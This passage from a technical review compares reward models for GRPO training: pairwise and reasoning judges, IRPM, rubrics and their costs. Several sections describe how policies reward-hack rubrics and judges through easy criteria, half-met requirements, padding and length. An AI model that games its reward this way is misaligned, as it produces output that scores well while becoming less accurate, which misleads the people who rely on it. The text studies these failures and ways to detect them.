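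Ablations suggest that cycles matter little. A single plane is already enough to represent the cycle above, and the win rate with one plane was 44.2%, so most of the gain came from going from one plane to three. Normalising all the planes together lowered the win rate by about 4 points. Removing the controller lowered it by 3.7 points after three epochs and 8.7 after five.

### What comparisons cost

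GPRS and GPRL process each response once and then compare the results with simple arithmetic. A judge that reads two responses and writes a verdict must generate text for every pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. The usual way to turn its verdicts into rewards is to count each response's wins, which GRPO can then normalise.

| Method | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
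|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, GPRS or GPRL | 8 short passes | 64 short passes |
| GRRM | 1 long text | 1 very long text |
| Written judgement of each response | 8 texts | 64 texts |
| Written judgement of each pair | 28 texts | 2,016 texts |

Knockout tournaments and comparing every response with one reference both need fewer comparisons. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM* that nobody has clearly measured how much using a single reference reduces quality.

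### Reward models that write before judging

RM-R1 (Chen, Li et al., 2025) compares two responses to a prompt. It first classifies the prompt as a reasoning problem or ordinary chat. For a reasoning problem, it works out its own solution and checks both responses against it. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria, explains them and compares the responses on each one. In both cases, it then picks the better response.

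RM-R1 first learns from examples written by stronger models, and GRPO then trains it further. During GRPO, RM-R1 writes several judgements of the same pair of responses. A judgement earns +1 if its verdict matches the preference label and −1 if it doesn't. If six of eight judgements match, those six each get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two each get −1.73. This training treats the label as a verifiable answer, so a wrong label reinforces whatever reasoning led to the wrong verdict.

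*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge in a similar way, but the judge first chooses a few of nine criteria and then rereads the responses using only those. The reward is 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for text in the wrong format. Because GRPO normalises rewards within a group, one badly formatted judgement changes the advantages of all the others. In a group of eight with one badly formatted judgement, three wrong verdicts and four correct ones, the advantages are −2.62, +0.20 and +0.51 respectively. Training therefore reinforces even the wrong verdicts until the judge has learned the format.

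RM-R1's best 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5 over three benchmarks, against 78.8 for the best scalar model in the comparison. It was ahead on RM-Bench (83.9 to 70.9) but behind on RewardBench (90.9 to 95.1). Skywork's later scalar model, with 8 billion parameters and much more training data, scored 96.0 on RM-Bench, so a reward model can resist misleading style without written reasoning.

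Song and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, with three 32-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same 21,000 pairs. The average over RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 71.6 for a Bradley-Terry model, 77.7 for a judge that wrote about each pair before judging it, and 77.1 for their own model, IRPM. Writing before judging helped, at least with this amount of data.

IRPM reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. Its training data contain only preference pairs, so it learns the scores indirectly. For each pair, it writes several critiques of the chosen response and several of the rejected one. A critique of the chosen response gets a reward of +1 if its score is above the mean score of the rejected response, and −1 otherwise. The rule for the rejected response is the reverse. Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 8, and the rejected one gets 6,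 7, 5 and 6, with a mean of 6. The critique that gave the chosen response a 6 gets −1, and the other three get +1. If the pair is labelled "much better", the score must exceed the mean by more than one point.

Song and colleagues also tried rewarding critiques in proportion to the Bradley-Terry probability that their scores implied. Training collapsed because the model kept widening the gap between scores after their order was correct, and GRPO's normalisation amplified this.

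They measured the time each kind of reward model takes, using the same 32-billion-parameter base model and the same hardware:

| Reward model | Training it | One policy run | Scoring, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

Once trained, IRPM makes each policy run 9 hours longer than the scalar model does, while RM-R1 makes it 70 hours longer. But IRPM gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs, and GRPO can't learn from such ties. Averaging eight scores per response reduced ties to 0.5% of pairs but took eight times as much computation.

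A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with IRPM improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and did better than one trained with a scalar model. But the scalar model, an early 27-billion-parameter one from Skywork, scored only 67.3 on RM-Bench, compared with 79.6 for IRPM. MMLU-Pro also doesn't test whether the policy got better at open-ended requests.

### Rubrics and checkers

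A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. GRPO then uses this number like any other score. In one variation, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge rates a research report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the reward also includes terms for format, citations and tool use.

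When a reward adds up scores for separate criteria, a response can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easier ones (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026). Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 4 to warning about a dangerous drug interaction, and weights of 2, 2 and 1 to three minor points. A response that gives only the warning scores 0.44. One that covers only the minor points scores 0.56, so GRPO reinforces the dangerous response. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

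In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on medical and science questions. To measure the judge's errors, they took the criteria it had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving credit for a two-part requirement when the response met only one part, or for a claim that the response only implied.

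A stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. Strong models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, but those without it preferred the original policy's. The trained policy's responses had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Developers can put a rubric in the policy's own prompt, which they can't do with a scalar reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. In all four training runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' reward peaked. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, without human judgements or a stronger judge, but it can't reveal flaws that the rubric leaves out.

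Biases in a real judge are hard to separate from one another. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore add known biases to a judge so that they can identify when a policy starts to exploit each one.

The main options compare as follows:

| Reward | What it can score | Cost per response | How policies exploit it |
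|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar preference model | Any text similar to its training data | One short pass | Length, formatting, stock phrases |
| Judge that compares or reasons | Any text the judge can understand | A written judgement, or several | Errors that sound plausible, biases of the judge |
| Rubric | Prompts for which someone can write criteria | One judge call, or one per criterion | Easy criteria, half-met requirements, padding |
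| Checking program | Answers with a definite test | Usually very little | Cases that the test misses |

(The judge in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) evaluates all the criteria in a single call.)

### Do rubrics make preference models unnecessary?

DeepSeek has stopped using scalar reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still trains specialist models with GRPO, but for tasks that are hard to verify it now uses rubrics and a judge that writes out its reasoning. The judge is the policy itself, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek describes the scores as highly robust and says the method needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but its account of the method gives no measurements to support this. Because the same network writes and judges, it may overlook the same kinds of mistakes in both roles.

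Baldo and colleagues cite the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot as further examples of rubric-based rewards. Reflection AI also used language-model judges for Beam, but kept recalibrating them on human comparisons.

The case for rubrics is that people can read them, correct them and write new ones for each prompt. Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models are still valuable for work like counselling and fiction, because a rubric rewards only what its authors thought to write down. A preference label can reflect a quality that the labeller couldn't have put into words. Rubrics are difficult even for experts, and Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated chatbot responses with a shared one.

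Mahmoud and colleagues' results support this objection, since their rubrics missed qualities that judges without a rubric noticed. But the preference models in Baldo and colleagues' own experiments also rewarded habits that made the text worse, which the team addressed by adding written penalties. Both kinds of reward need correction to be safe to optimise for long.

The dispute is therefore mostly about where human preferences should enter the process. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses those preferences to train the model that writes the rubrics. GRPO rewards this model when the report people preferred scores higher under its criteria. The criteria remain readable, and the preference labels can teach the model to include things nobody had thought to ask for, if it can express them as criteria.
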